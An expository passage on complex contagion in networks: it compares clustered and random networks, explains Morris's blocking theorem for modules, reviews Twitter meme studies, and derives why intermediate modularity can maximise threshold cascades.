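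The comparison is between ring lattices, in which everyone is linked to the k nearest people, and random networks of the same size and degree. The seeds are one random person and i − 1 of that person's neighbours, just enough to supply reinforcement.

With six neighbours per person and a reinforcement threshold of three, there are three seeds. On a large random network, the first seed is connected to the other two, so it has four neighbours who are not seeds, while the others have five each. Together they expose 14 people, almost certainly once each. On the ring, three adjacent seeds expose only six people, of whom two are exposed to one seed, two to two seeds and two to all three. The ring produces almost as many exposures as the random network, 12 instead of 14, but they reach far fewer people and provide much more reinforcement.

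Which is better depends on p1. If T = 1 and p2 = 0.8, the expected numbers of new adopters in the first step are:

| p1 | Random network | Clustered ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The random network gains 1.4 adopters for every 0.1 added to p1, because all 14 people adopt with probability p1. The ring gains less because its exposures overlap. But a lead in the first step doesn't guarantee a large cascade. At p1 = 0.1, the three seeds produce fewer than three new adopters on average on either network, so the behaviour will probably die out on both.

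On a large random network p2 hardly matters at the start, and cascades begin, as before, when an adopter's chance of persuading each neighbour reaches 1/(k − 1). With T steps in which to do so, p1 must be at least

p1* = 1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T).

With ten neighbours, p1* is 0.11 for one step of influence and 0.023 for five steps, because each neighbour then hears the message five times. On the ring, a high p2 can make up for a low p1, which gives four possible outcomes.

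| p1 | p2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below p1* | High | The behaviour spreads further on the clustered network |
| Above p1* | Only a little higher than p1 | It spreads further on the random network |
| High | High | It fills both networks, but the random one faster |
| Low | Low | It spreads little on either |

Wan and colleagues counted one network as ahead of another if, averaged over 100 runs, the behaviour reached at least 5 per cent more of its population. Clustered networks were ahead in at most 22 per cent of the parameter space (all combinations with p1 no greater than p2), with ten neighbours, a reinforcement threshold of two and one step of influence. The share fell when the reinforcement threshold was higher or influence lasted longer. It also fell when people had more neighbours, except in networks where they had very few. When influence lasted for the whole simulation, clustered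 networks were ahead only if p1 was almost zero.

This partly conflicts with Sassine and Rahmandad, who concluded that short-lived influence holds back spread on random networks but not on clustered ones. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to Sassine and Rahmandad having studied only p2 = 1, where reinforced adoption is certain. With four neighbours per person, increasing the duration of influence, T, from one to five made no difference on the clustered network at p2 = 1, but a large difference when p2 was below 1.

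### The shape of the clustered network

On a ring, a few neighbouring people at the edge of the active stretch can block a cascade completely if they fail to adopt, but on a two-dimensional lattice the cascade can go round them. Wan and colleagues found that behaviours spread on these lattices at lower values of p1 and p2 than on rings, which enlarged the region where clustering had the advantage.

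Centola's networks were two-dimensional, with few neighbours per person, and the influence of an email probably did not last long. All three features favour clustering. When Wan and colleagues simulated networks like his, they found combinations of p1 and p2 that reproduced his result and many others that did not. At p1 = 0.2 and p2 between 0.4 and 0.8, some runs could reproduce his result while others did not, and Centola had only six pairs of networks. His result is good evidence that clustering can help a behaviour spread, but the conditions of his experiment made clustering more likely to help.

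Wan and colleagues also found that, with eight neighbours and one step of influence, some behaviours spread furthest on a partly rewired ring, which lies between a lattice and a fully random network. One of these behaviours had p1 = 0.1 and p2 = 0.5, close to the boundary between the outcomes in the table. The remaining triangles reinforced adoption, and the rewired links let the behaviour start in new places.

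### What a share of parameter space means

The figure of 22 per cent is the share of combinations of p1 and p2 in which clustering was ahead, not the chance that it would help a real behaviour. Every combination counts equally, including those in which one exposure persuades nine people out of ten. When p1 is well above p1*, a random network can spread the behaviour without reinforcement, so clustering can add little. Combinations with p1 below p1* make up only 1 − (1 − p1*)² of the space, or 21 per cent with ten neighbours and one step of influence, so clustering was ahead in about as much of the space as it could have been.

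The share would be much larger for behaviours that most people ignore at first. If p1 is at most 0.1, clustering does better in about 85 per cent of the remaining combinations, according to the approximate boundary that Wan and colleagues derived for the ring. Their simulations show that this boundary somewhat overstates how often the ring does better, but the share would still be well above 22 per cent. With five steps of influence, however, p1* falls to 0.023, and many of the same behaviours would spread on the random network too.

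How much reinforcement real behaviours receive is a better guide. Clustered networks were ahead by 5 per cent only when p2 was at least 1.9 times p1. Wan and colleagues argue that measured ratios rarely exceed two, so clustering would seldom help much. The required ratio is this high partly because of the ring. The 1.9 figure came from networks with 20 neighbours per person, and in networks of separate triangles with the same degree, the F2 condition would require a ratio of only 1.11 at the point where cascades begin.

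Two independent exposures almost double a small chance of adoption, so finding that people with two adopting friends adopt twice as often as people with one is not evidence of reinforcement. In the model, this result would mean that p2 is about equal to p1. Eckles and colleagues report that one more adopting contact raises adoption less than fivefold in the studies they reviewed, so ratios could still be well above 1.9.

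Reinforcement occurs outside the laboratory. Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, analysed a country-scale marketing experiment that randomly exposed people to one or two friends who had been encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. Signals from two friends amplified each other, and the strength of the effect depended on how embedded people were in the network. The experiment did not vary the network, so it does not show that clustering would have increased data sales. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents adopt with probability of about 0 without reinforcement and 1 with it, the conditions under which clustering helps most.

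### Firms that copy successful neighbours

*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) appears to give strong evidence against clustering. It simulates 1,000 firms deciding whether to adopt a digital technology. Each firm looks only at neighbours that are outperforming it and adopts when the share of them that have adopted reaches its threshold, which averages 0.7. Firms have four neighbours on average, and three firms start as adopters.

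Cascades almost never happened on clustered rings with up to 20 per cent of their links rewired, but they happened in 48 per cent of runs with 40 per cent rewired and in 94 per cent of runs with all links rewired. Rewiring removed triangles, but it also shortened the average path between firms, from about 30 links with 1 per cent rewired to fewer than six with 40 per cent rewired. Almirall and colleagues therefore attribute the change to "network reach" in general, not to the loss of triangles or the shorter paths alone.

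The paper's definition of a cascade also favours networks with short paths. At least half the firms must adopt, and adoption must rise by at least two percentage points in at least one period. On an unrewired ring with four neighbours per firm, three seeds can convert at most 12 firms per period, or 1.2 per cent, even if every firm adopts as soon as one neighbour has. Adoption could therefore reach every firm without counting as a cascade, so a cascade probability near zero on a clustered network could mean that adoption was slow rather than that it stopped.

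The rule hardly tests complex contagion in such a sparse network. A firm with four neighbours may have only one or two that outperform it, so one successful adopter is often enough. We would expect clustering to hinder a contagion that needs only one exposure. When Almirall and colleagues required at least two successful adopters, cascades disappeared even on the fully rewired network.

When each firm had 50 neighbours, the typical adopter had seen 25 successful examples, and cascades could occur under the stricter rule if there were enough seeds. But these experiments varied the number of neighbours and the seeds, not the amount of rewiring, so they do not show whether clustering helps when firms need reinforcement.

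The comparisons by Centola and by Wan and colleagues both confound clustering with path length. Rewiring a lattice removes triangles and also shortens paths, so some of the random network's advantage in speed and reach may come from the shorter paths rather than the loss of clustering.

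## When does a module keep a cascade in or out?

Whether a threshold cascade can enter a group depends on the share of each member's links that are inside the group. Morris (2000) derived the exact condition in *Contagion*.

### The blocking theorem

Suppose a node activates only when more than a fraction θ of its neighbours are active. A cascade then cannot enter a group that contains no seeds if every member has at least a fraction 1 − θ of its neighbours inside the group.

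To prove this, suppose that a member did activate. When the first one did, no other member was active, so all its active neighbours were outside the group. But at most a fraction θ of its neighbours are outside, which is too few to activate it.

The converse also holds. When a cascade stops, every node still inactive has at most a fraction θ of its neighbours active, so at least 1 − θ of them are inactive. The inactive nodes therefore form a group of the same kind. A set of seeds activates the whole network unless the other nodes contain such a group. Morris proved his version for infinite populations, and *Cascading Behavior in Networks* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) proves both directions for finite ones.

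Suppose each node has ten links and fails only when more than a fraction θ = 0.4 of its neighbours have failed. A module then keeps out a cascade that starts elsewhere if each member has at least six links inside the module, because even if every outside node fails, no member loses more than four of its ten neighbours. Under Watts's rule, which Morris, and Easley and Kleinberg, also use, a node fails as soon as the fraction reaches θ, so each member needs a seventh inside link.

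The theorem explains why seeding nodes 1 to 4 in the eight-node network could not activate node 5 at θ = 0.4. Node 5 has two of its three neighbours in its own module, and nodes 6 to 8 have all of theirs there. But a blocking group need not be a module. When nodes 1 and 8 were the seeds, the cascade stopped at once because the other six nodes, three from each module, formed a blocking group.

To test whether a module in a known network keeps cascades out, we can make every node outside it active and apply the threshold rule until nothing changes. The nodes still inactive are the part of the module that no outside cascade can reach. If every node has ten links and stays inactive while at least six of its neighbours are inactive, this part is the module's 6-core, the largest group whose members each have at least six neighbours in it. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) gives a more general correspondence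 between cohesive groups and cores.

### Same degree, similar clustering, different limits

One of Morris's examples shows how much the placement of links matters. People stand on an endless line, each linked to the five nearest on either side. The first person beyond a long active stretch has half their neighbours in it, so a finite group of seeds can activate everyone at any θ up to 0.5.

In another network, people form regions of nine, arranged in a line. Each person is linked to the other eight in the region and to one person in each adjoining region. Everyone still has ten links, and the clustering coefficient is 0.62 instead of 0.67. But when one region is fully active, people in the next have only one active neighbour in ten, so the cascade stops at the border unless θ is 0.1 or less.

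Morris also proved that 0.5 is the highest possible limit in any network. If every node has ten links and needs six active neighbours to activate, each activation removes at least six links from the frontier between active and inactive nodes and adds at most four, so the frontier shrinks by at least two links. A group of S seeds starts with at most 10S frontier links and can therefore activate at most 5S other nodes, regardless of how the network is connected.

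### Why an average is not enough

Morris measures a group's cohesion by the member with the smallest share of neighbours inside the group. In a long stretch of people on a line, almost everyone has all their neighbours inside the stretch, but the two people at its ends do not, and a cascade can enter through them. *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* (2010) points out that Morris's conditions therefore have to be checked node by node.

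Random networks with modules rarely pass such a check. In the two-module networks of Nematzadeh and colleagues, with an average of 20 links per node and θ = 0.4, a cascade could fill the second module once about 22 per cent of links connected the two modules. Members of a module still had, on average, 78 per cent of their neighbours inside it, well above the 60 per cent in the theorem.

A cascade can enter a module through nodes that have more bridges than average. As a simple example, suppose that every node has ten links and each link has a 20 per cent chance of being a bridge to the other module. The average node has two bridges, but 12 per cent of nodes have at least four and 3 per cent have at least five. If a node needs four active neighbours to activate, the 12 per cent activate once the other module is active. They then help to activate their neighbours inside the module, and equations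 like those of Nematzadeh and colleagues predict that almost the whole module will activate. If a node needs five active neighbours, the cascade stops after reaching about 5 per cent of the module. If every node had exactly two bridges, the average would be the same, but the cascade would not enter the module in either case.

The average is a better guide when nodes have many links. With 100 links per node and the same 20 per cent chance, fewer than one node in 100,000 has 40 or more bridges.

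Even a group that passes the check can be very close to failing it. Suppose a module has 100 nodes, each with six inside links and four bridges, and a node activates when more than four of its ten neighbours are active. If every node outside activates, the module's 400 bridges still don't activate any node inside, because each has only four active neighbours. But if two bridges replace one inside link, the two nodes it connected have five bridges each, and both activate. Each of their neighbours inside then has five active neighbours and activates too, and the cascade spreads through the whole module as long as its inside links still connect all its members.

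### Seeds inside, varying thresholds and stray adoptions

The same module can fail when the theorem's other assumptions do not hold. A single seed inside would activate nobody if the outside were healthy, but if everything outside has failed, the seed gives each of its neighbours a fifth active neighbour and brings down the module. A module can therefore withstand an outside failure or an inside failure alone, but not both at once.

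A single node with a lower threshold also lets the cascade into the module. At θ = 0.3, its four bridges are enough to activate it, and its neighbours follow. Easley and Kleinberg extend the theorem to varying thresholds by requiring each member to have enough links inside the module for its own threshold. Applying this guarantee requires knowing every member's threshold, because the average can again look safe when one member fails the condition.

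If nodes occasionally activate below their thresholds, as in the model of Eckles and colleagues, no number of inside links guarantees that a module will keep a cascade out forever. Suppose that each of the 100 members has a 0.1 per cent chance of activating this way at each step while the outside is active. On average, the first will activate after about ten steps, and the rest will follow. A larger margin helps. If each member had eight inside links and two bridges, it would also need three active neighbours inside the module, so a single activation would not spread.

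However, more inside links help a cascade that starts within the module. If half of a module's members are seeds, a remaining member with eight inside links has four active neighbours inside on average, while one with six has three. Nematzadeh and colleagues saw both effects of cohesion when they seeded 13 per cent of all nodes, all in one module. The cascade filled that module if there were few enough bridges, but it never filled the other. With more seeds, it filled both at intermediate levels of modularity.

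Cohesion can also speed up adoption when people make random errors. Morris describes a result by Peyton Young in which a behaviour with a low enough threshold takes over quickly if everyone belongs to some small, close-knit group. The groups need not be connected, because each can start its own cascade by chance. Dividing a population into tight modules therefore gives little protection if the same failure can arise independently in each.

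### When one bridge is enough

In simple contagion, a single active neighbour can be enough to activate a node, so the links inside a module do not guarantee, as they can under a threshold rule, that it will block a cascade. If each of the 400 bridges that let no threshold cascade through transmits a simple contagion independently with a probability of only 1 per cent, the chance that at least one does so is 98 per cent.

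If active nodes stay active and keep exposing their neighbours, a simple contagion will eventually cross any working bridge between modules, so modules can only delay it. If people can recover before passing it on, modules can also reduce its final size. Salathé and Jones (2010), in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, simulated such diseases on networks of small, dense communities joined by random links. More outbreaks died out locally when modularity was high (Q of about 0.9) than when it was moderate (about 0.76). Those that spread further tended to pass from one community to the next, so large epidemics lasted longer and had fewer new cases at any one time. Variation in how many contacts people had barely changed with modularity, so it could not explain the difference.

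Salathé and Jones also tested whom to vaccinate when vaccine is scarce. In strongly modular networks, vaccinating people who lay on many of the shortest paths between others prevented more infections than vaccinating those with the most contacts. Many of the people on these paths connected communities but didn't have unusually many contacts. Vaccinating them helps less when modularity is extreme, because outbreaks then seldom leave the community where they start.

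Stegehuis, van der Hofstad and van Leeuwaarden (2016), in *Epidemic spreading on complex networks with community structures*, built random networks with the same communities as real ones and found that community structure could either help or hinder simple contagion. How the links were arranged within each community made little difference, probably because the communities were already dense.

### Memes in Twitter communities

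Lilian Weng, Filippo Menczer and Yong-Yeol Ahn looked for trapping in a 2013 study of Twitter. Their data covered about 12 million tweets over 33 days and a network of 595,460 users, in which two users were linked if they followed each other. They treated each hashtag as a meme and used two algorithms to find communities in the network.

In *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter* (2019), Li, Cranmer and colleagues reanalysed Weng, Menczer and Ahn's data and adapted two of their measures of concentration. One is the share of adopters who belong to the community with the most adopters. The other is entropy, which is zero if all the activity is in one community and rises as it spreads more evenly over more communities. Weng, Menczer and Ahn also counted how many of each adopter's contacts had already used the hashtag.

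One study compared the spread of hashtags with four simulated processes: random spreading, a simple epidemic, an epidemic that favoured similar people, and a contagion with social reinforcement. Shai, Stanley and colleagues (2017) recount in *Case studies in network community detection* that memes were much more likely to spread along links within communities than between them. Memes that stayed small were concentrated in a few communities, as in complex contagion. Viral memes crossed communities more easily and needed fewer exposures per adopter, much like a simple epidemic.

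Retweets also spread more often along links within communities than along links between them. Tsugawa (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of the Relation between Community Structure and Cascading Retweet Diffusion*, studied 351,870 Japanese-speaking users and found an average of 1.32 retweets per link within communities and 0.71 per link between them. Tweets first retweeted by someone in another community received about 1.5 times as many further retweets as those first retweeted within the author's own community.

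The studies disagree about how well community structure predicts popularity. The 2013 study found that it greatly improved predictions of which memes would go viral, and Weng, Menczer and Ahn (2014), in *Predicting Successful Memes using Network and Community Structure*, found it more informative than the other features they tested. Tsugawa found that it added little once a model included features such as the author's past influence and the tweet's content. The results may differ because hashtags and retweets spread differently. But the 2013 study also used a weaker baseline, a model that included only the number of early users and the number of their neighbours.

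None of these results shows that reinforcement caused the trapping. Members of a community often share interests, so a hashtag about a local team or a programming language could stay within one community even if nobody influenced anyone else. Similarly, a hashtag's broad appeal might explain both why it crosses communities and why it becomes popular, without the crossing causing the popularity.

Many hashtags may not have spread through the network at all. In a sample of 100,000 tweets, Li and colleagues found that only 23.8 per cent came after a tweet with the same hashtag from one of the user's contacts. The true share is probably higher, since the data include only contacts who followed each other, but people can also pick up a hashtag from television or the news. Centola avoided these problems by assigning people to networks at random, but his clustered networks were lattices without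 distinct modules.

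## Why can intermediate modularity make a cascade largest?

Links inside a module help a cascade that starts there but obstruct one that arrives from outside. To spread from one module to another, a cascade therefore needs enough links inside the first module to fill it and enough links between modules (bridges) to enter the second. If the total number of links is fixed, adding a bridge means removing a link inside a module, so the cascade may reach the second module only at an intermediate level of modularity.

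### Earlier models of coupled modules

In *Cascading Dynamics in Modular Networks*, Galstyan and Cohen (2007) studied how a cascade spreads from one module to another. Their network had a small module of 5,000 nodes and a large one of 15,000. Nodes averaged 15 neighbours in their own module. Nodes in the small module also averaged four neighbours in the large one, and nodes in the large module averaged 1.3 neighbours in the small one. Seeds made up 10 per cent of the small module. A node became eligible to activate once the number, rather than the fraction, of its active neighbours reached H, and then activated with probability 0.1 at each step.

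With H = 2, the cascade filled both modules quickly. With H = 4, it filled the small module, seemed to stall, and then surged through the large one. A short calculation shows that, at the start, about 7 per cent of the unseeded nodes in the small module have four active neighbours, but almost none in the large module do. Once the small module is full, about 5 per cent of nodes in the large module have four, and these set off the second surge.

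Galstyan and Cohen derived the minimum number of bridges needed for the second surge, but nothing in their model set a maximum, because adding bridges did not remove links within communities, and a node that needed four active neighbours still needed four regardless of how many inactive neighbours it had.

In *Cascades on correlated and modular random networks*, Gleeson (2008) introduced the method for calculating cascade sizes in such networks and tested it against simulations of innovations spreading through a modular network. Snyder, Cai and D'Souza (2020) explain in *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* that the method applies whenever active nodes stay active and an extra active neighbour never makes a node less likely to activate. The threshold rule meets both conditions.

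### The two-module model

Nematzadeh and colleagues used the random network with two equal modules, A and B, in which a fraction μ of all links are bridges. Most of their simulations used networks of 131,056 nodes with 20 neighbours on average, and every node had a threshold of θ = 0.4. They chose all the seeds at random from A. For each setting, they averaged the final share of active nodes over 1,000 runs, each with a new network and new seeds.

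Let ρ0 be the fraction of the whole network that starts active. Since A contains half the nodes, the share of A that starts active is s = 2ρ0. The simplest way to predict the outcome is a mean-field approximation, which treats a node's neighbours as independent random draws. It gives the final active shares of the two modules, ρ_A and ρ_B, as

ρ_A = s + (1 − s) Σ_k p_k Σ_{m > θk} Bin(m; k, x_A)

ρ_B = Σ_k p_k Σ_{m > θk} Bin(m; k, x_B)

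with

x_A = (1 − μ)ρ_A + μρ_B and x_B = (1 − μ)ρ_B + μρ_A.

Here x_A is the probability that a random neighbour of a node in A is active. The neighbour is in A with probability 1 − μ and in B with probability μ. A neighbour in A is active with probability ρ_A, and one in B is active with probability ρ_B. The binomial term Bin(m; k, x_A) is the probability that exactly m of a node's k neighbours are active. The inner sum adds these probabilities over every m large enough to activate the node, and the outer sum averages over degrees, with p_k the share of nodes with k neighbours. A node in A is active either because it was a seed or because enough of its neighbours are active. The equation for B has no seed term.

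To solve the equations, we start with ρ_A = s and ρ_B = 0, calculate x_A and x_B, use them to update ρ_A and ρ_B, and repeat until the values stop changing.

The sums above start at the first whole number above θk, but the paper's sums start at θk rounded up to a whole number. The paper's starting point conflicts with its update rule, under which a node activates only if more than θk of its neighbours are active. At θ = 0.4 the difference affects nodes whose degree is a multiple of five, about one in five. The calculations below follow the update rule.

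### Why the tree-like equations fit better

The mean-field equations predict global cascades in some conditions where the simulations show none. According to *Message-Passing Methods for Complex Contagions* (Gleeson and Porter, 2017), this happens because the equations do not account for the direction in which a cascade spreads.

Before node i activates, a neighbour j with k neighbours can have at most k − 1 active ones, because i itself is inactive. This limit applies when we work out whether j can help to activate i. The mean-field equations instead draw all k of j's neighbours at random, so i may already count as active, which in effect lets two inactive nodes help to activate each other.

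The tree-like approximation removes this error by treating the network as a tree in which activation travels only upwards, from children to parents. Let y_A be the probability that a child in A is active while its parent is still inactive. Then

y_A = s + (1 − s) Σ_k (kp_k/z) Σ_{m > θk} Bin(m; k − 1, x_A)

x_A = (1 − μ)y_A + μy_B

and the equations for B are the same with the modules exchanged and no seeds. There are two changes. The node has only k − 1 neighbours that could be active, although it still needs more than θk of them. The weight kp_k/z replaces p_k, as in the cascade condition, because the node is reached along a link. After solving for x_A, we obtain the final active share of A by counting all k neighbours:

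ρ_A = s + (1 − s) Σ_k p_k Σ_{m > θk} Bin(m; k, x_A).

(The 2014 paper prints y_A in place of x_A in this last step, which would leave out the bridges. Melnik, Porter and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics on Modular Networks with Heterogeneous Correlations*, give the correct form.)

One inactive neighbour among 20 makes a noticeable difference. If each of the neighbours that could be active is active with a probability of 0.25, an unseeded node has a 6.5 per cent chance of activating under the mean-field equations and a 4.4 per cent chance under the tree-like equations. This gap grows because each node that the mean-field equations wrongly count as active makes its neighbours more likely to activate. The tree-like results agreed very closely with the simulations, as expected in large, sparse networks with few short loops.

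### How a cascade fills both modules

Suppose 17 per cent of all nodes are seeds, so they make up 34 per cent of A. If there are no bridges, 34 per cent of the neighbours of a node in A are active at the start. At μ = 1/2, half its neighbours are in B, where nothing is active yet, so only 17 per cent of its neighbours are active. The table shows the effect on an unseeded node in A with exactly 20 neighbours, which needs nine active neighbours to activate.

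| μ | Active neighbours of a node in A at the start | Chance that it activates at the first step | Active neighbours of a node in B if all of A activates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 21% | 0% | A fills, B does not |
| 0.1 | 30.6% | 13% | 10% | A fills, B does not |
| 0.25 | 25.5% | 4.6% | 25% | both fill |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.3% | 50% | neither fills |

At μ = 0.5, there are more than enough bridges for the cascade to spread into B, but A never fills, so little activation crosses them. At μ = 0.1, the cascade fills A easily, but the average node in B has only two neighbours in A and needs about nine active neighbours to become active.

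At μ = 0.25 the cascade only just succeeds. In the tree-like equations, the active share of an A node's neighbours rises from 25.5 per cent to 27.9, 29.5, 30.8, 32.1 and 33.4 per cent over five steps. Growth slows at first, because few nodes are close to their thresholds, and then accelerates until almost all of A is active. About 6.5 per cent of the nodes in B, mostly those with unusually many bridges, then have enough active neighbours in A alone to activate, and the rest of B follows.

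This slow phase lasts longer near the limits of the range in which both modules fill. Nematzadeh, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal modularity in complex contagion*, measured how long networks of 8,192 nodes with the same seed fraction took to stop changing. The time was longest at both limits and shortest near the middle. At the lower limit the cascade has barely enough bridges to enter B, and at the upper limit it has barely enough links inside A to fill it.

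### One critical value behind the phase diagram

The tree-like equations also show how many seeds and bridges the cascade needs. Let G(x) be the probability that an unseeded node activates while its parent is inactive, if each of its other neighbours is active with probability x. Three different situations then lead to the same equation,

x = c + (1 − c)G(x),

with a different meaning for c in each:

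- In a module with no bridges, c is the share of its nodes that are seeds.
- In a network without modules (μ = 1/2), c is the share of all nodes that are seeds.
- In module B, once all of A is active, c is the fraction of links that are bridges, μ.

The third case has the same form as the first because a neighbour across a bridge to a full module is certain to be active, just as a seed is.

A cascade stalls if the equation has a solution at a low value of x. Rearranging gives c = (x − G(x))/(1 − G(x)), so the cascade stalls whenever c is below the right-hand side's peak at low x. With 20 neighbours on average and θ = 0.4, the peak is close to x = 0.27, where G is 0.0673 and the right-hand side is (0.27 − 0.0673)/0.9327, or about 0.217.

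This number determines three boundaries in the phase diagram. An isolated module fills only if seeds make up at least 21.7 per cent of it, which is 10.9 per cent of the whole network when all the seeds are in one module. A network without modules fills only if at least 21.7 per cent of its nodes are seeds. A full module A can fill B only if at least 21.7 per cent of links are bridges. Solving the equations for A at other values of μ gives the rest of the diagram up to μ = 1/2.

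| Seeds, as a fraction of all nodes | Seeds, as a fraction of A | A fills if | B also fills if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | never | never |
| 0.13 | 0.26 | μ is below about 0.13 | never |
| 0.17 | 0.34 | μ is below about 0.28 | μ is between about 0.22 and 0.28 |
| more than about 0.22 | more than about 0.44 | always | μ is above about 0.22 |

Nematzadeh and colleagues found this pattern. As the share of seed nodes rises above 17 per cent, the range of μ in which both modules fill widens, until extra bridges no longer stop A from filling.

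The number of seeds needed to fill A rises with μ, so a global cascade needs the fewest seeds at the smallest μ that lets B fill. Nematzadeh and colleagues put this value at μ ≈ 0.2175, which corresponds to a modularity Q of about 0.28. The equations above give the same μ to three decimal places. The printed equations, which count from θk upwards, give about 0.208, so Nematzadeh and colleagues appear to have used the strict rule in their calculations.

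At the optimal modularity, the cascade needs seeds in about 15 per cent of all nodes, nearly a third fewer than the almost 22 per cent needed in the network without modules.

If μ is slightly above the optimum, a few more seeds make up for it, but if μ is slightly below, no number of seeds in A can make the cascade fill B, because even a completely active A provides too few active neighbours. Snyder and colleagues proved that, when the modules have the same degree distribution, this lower limit on μ also doesn't depend on which nodes in A are the seeds.

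The calculation becomes simpler if every node has a very large number of neighbours, because each node then sees almost exactly the average. B fills if μ is above θ, and A fills if (1 − μ)s is above θ. At the lowest possible μ, seeds must make up θ/(1 − θ) of A, or

θ/(2(1 − θ))

of the whole network. A network without modules needs a seed fraction of θ. At θ = 0.4 the two figures are 33 and 40 per cent. Both are much higher than with 20 neighbours, where chance variation gives some nodes far more active neighbours than the average.

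Modules stop helping once θ reaches 1/2, because θ/(2(1 − θ)) is smaller than θ only when θ is below 1/2. Above that value, a full module A cannot fill B even when half of all links are bridges. The pattern in the 2014 paper also persisted up to a threshold of about 0.5 and changed above it.

### What happens when bridges do not replace inside links

The model keeps the number of links fixed, so every bridge that helps the cascade reach B replaces a link that could have helped it fill A. With 20 neighbours per node, the average node has 20 inside links and no bridges at μ = 0, about 15.7 inside links and 4.3 bridges at the optimum, and 10 of each at μ = 1/2.

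In practice, people can often add a bridge without giving up an existing link. Whether too many bridges can still stop the cascade then depends on the kind of threshold. Suppose we start at the optimum, with 34 per cent of A's nodes as seeds, and add bridges until each node has as many bridges as inside links. Nodes in A still start with just over five active neighbours on average, but these are now 17 per cent of their neighbours instead of 27 per cent. If the threshold is a fraction of neighbours, the extra bridges stop the cascade in A, just as replacing inside links would. If the threshold is a fixed number of active neighbours, as in the model of Galstyan and Cohen, the extra bridges don't hinder the cascade.

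The same distinction matters when someone removes bridges to contain a failure. Suppose a node has 16 inside links and four bridges to healthy nodes, and seven of its inside neighbours have failed. Those seven are 35 per cent of its neighbours, so it survives at θ = 0.4. If we cut the four bridges, the failed share rises to 44 per cent and the node fails. Cutting the bridges protects the other module but removes healthy neighbours that were keeping this node below its threshold. A node that fails only when eight neighbours have failed would survive either way.

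Simple contagion has no such optimum. If each link transmits independently, an active node with 19 other neighbours causes the same average number of new activations early on, whether those neighbours are in A or B. Replacing an inside link with a bridge therefore doesn't reduce the early spread, and it adds another route into B. The same change hinders a threshold cascade because a node activates only when several of its neighbours are active, and bridges make active nodes less likely to share a neighbour.

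In *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks*, Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn (2023) use this difference to test which type of contagion their model produces. People in the model influence one another's beliefs but also try to keep their own beliefs consistent. A belief that makes an inconsistent set consistent spreads like a simple contagion, while replacing one consistent set with another takes repeated exposure, as in complex contagion. In simulations on networks with modules, they found an optimal modularity, which they took as further evidence that the model can produce complex contagion.

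### An independent finding and a replication

Melnik and colleagues independently found the same two limits in networks that look more like observed ones. Their networks had 25,000 nodes, with ten neighbours on average and at most 30, in modules of 2,500 to 5,000 nodes. Every node had a threshold of 0.18, and seeds made up 5 per cent of the largest module, at most 250 nodes or 1 per cent of the network. As the share of bridges rose, the cascade at first stayed in the largest module, then spread to others, and finally failed even in the module where it started. A calculation that used the nodes' degrees but ignored the modules predicted almost no spread at any share of bridges.

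Their tree-like equations located both limits only roughly. In the networks, each node had almost exactly the same share of bridges, whereas the equations assume that the share varies randomly from node to node. When Melnik and colleagues generated networks with the same average mixing and this random variation, the equations fitted very well. Here too, the average share of bridges is not enough to locate the limits.

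Curato and Lillo (2016), in *Optimal information diffusion in stochastic block models*, repeated the 2014 simulations with the same threshold, average degree and seed fraction of 0.17, but on networks of only 1,000 nodes. As they increased the share of bridges, the cascade again filled one module, then both, then neither. The mean-field equations again predicted too many global cascades, while the tree-like equations fitted well. Results varied little between runs except very close to the limits, and networks of 10,000 nodes gave essentially the same averages. The effect therefore does not require the very large networks that the theory assumes.

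## How far does the result on optimal modularity generalize?

The optimum arose in a network of two equal modules, with every seed in one module and adopters who never changed back. It can arise without some of these conditions, but only if some part of the network has a larger share of the seeds than the rest.

### More than two modules

Suppose the network has d equal modules, all the seeds are in module A, and bridges are equally common between every pair of modules. Then a share μ/(d − 1) of each outside node's neighbours are in A. Once A is full, this share plays the same role as μ in the two-module network. At θ = 0.4 and 20 neighbours per node, the share must reach about 21.7 per cent for the other modules to fill.

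For one fully active module to tip the rest of the network, the share of links that run between modules, μ, must reach about 0.43 with three equal modules and about 0.65 with four. With five, one module cannot tip the rest, because that would take μ ≈ 0.87 and the modules have already disappeared at μ = 0.8, where a node is no more likely to link to a member of its own module than to anyone else.

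If there are d modules and nodes have very many neighbours, a cascade that has filled module A spreads beyond it only if μ/(d − 1) is above θ. Modules reduce the number of seeds needed only if θ is below 1/d, which is 0.5 with two modules, as before, and 0.1 with ten.

In their 2018 chapter, Nematzadeh and colleagues used lower thresholds for networks with more modules and still found that cascades were largest at intermediate values of μ. They found the same result on benchmark graphs, artificial networks whose module sizes and degrees vary widely, as in many observed networks. These graphs had 25,000 nodes with ten neighbours on average, and θ was 0.3.

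The optimum is harder to find when modules form a chain. Snyder and colleagues arranged three to ten modules in a ring, with bridges only between adjacent modules, and set θ at 0.4. Cascades filled the whole ring only if at least about a quarter of each module's links led to each of the two adjacent modules. That leaves at most about half of its links inside, which makes the first module hard to fill. Cascades spread around the ring only when the seeds were the nodes with the most neighbours. Random seeds at best filled the module they started in.

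### Seeds in every module

The 2018 chapter also considers seeds scattered at random over a network of 25,600 nodes, divided into 160 modules of 160 nodes each. An intermediate range of μ again gave the largest cascades. But when every module had exactly the same number of seeds, μ did not affect the final cascade size.

In the equations, if every module has the same share of seeds, a neighbour is active with the same probability y in every module. The probability that a random neighbour is active is then (1 − μ)y + μy = y, so it does not matter how many links are bridges.

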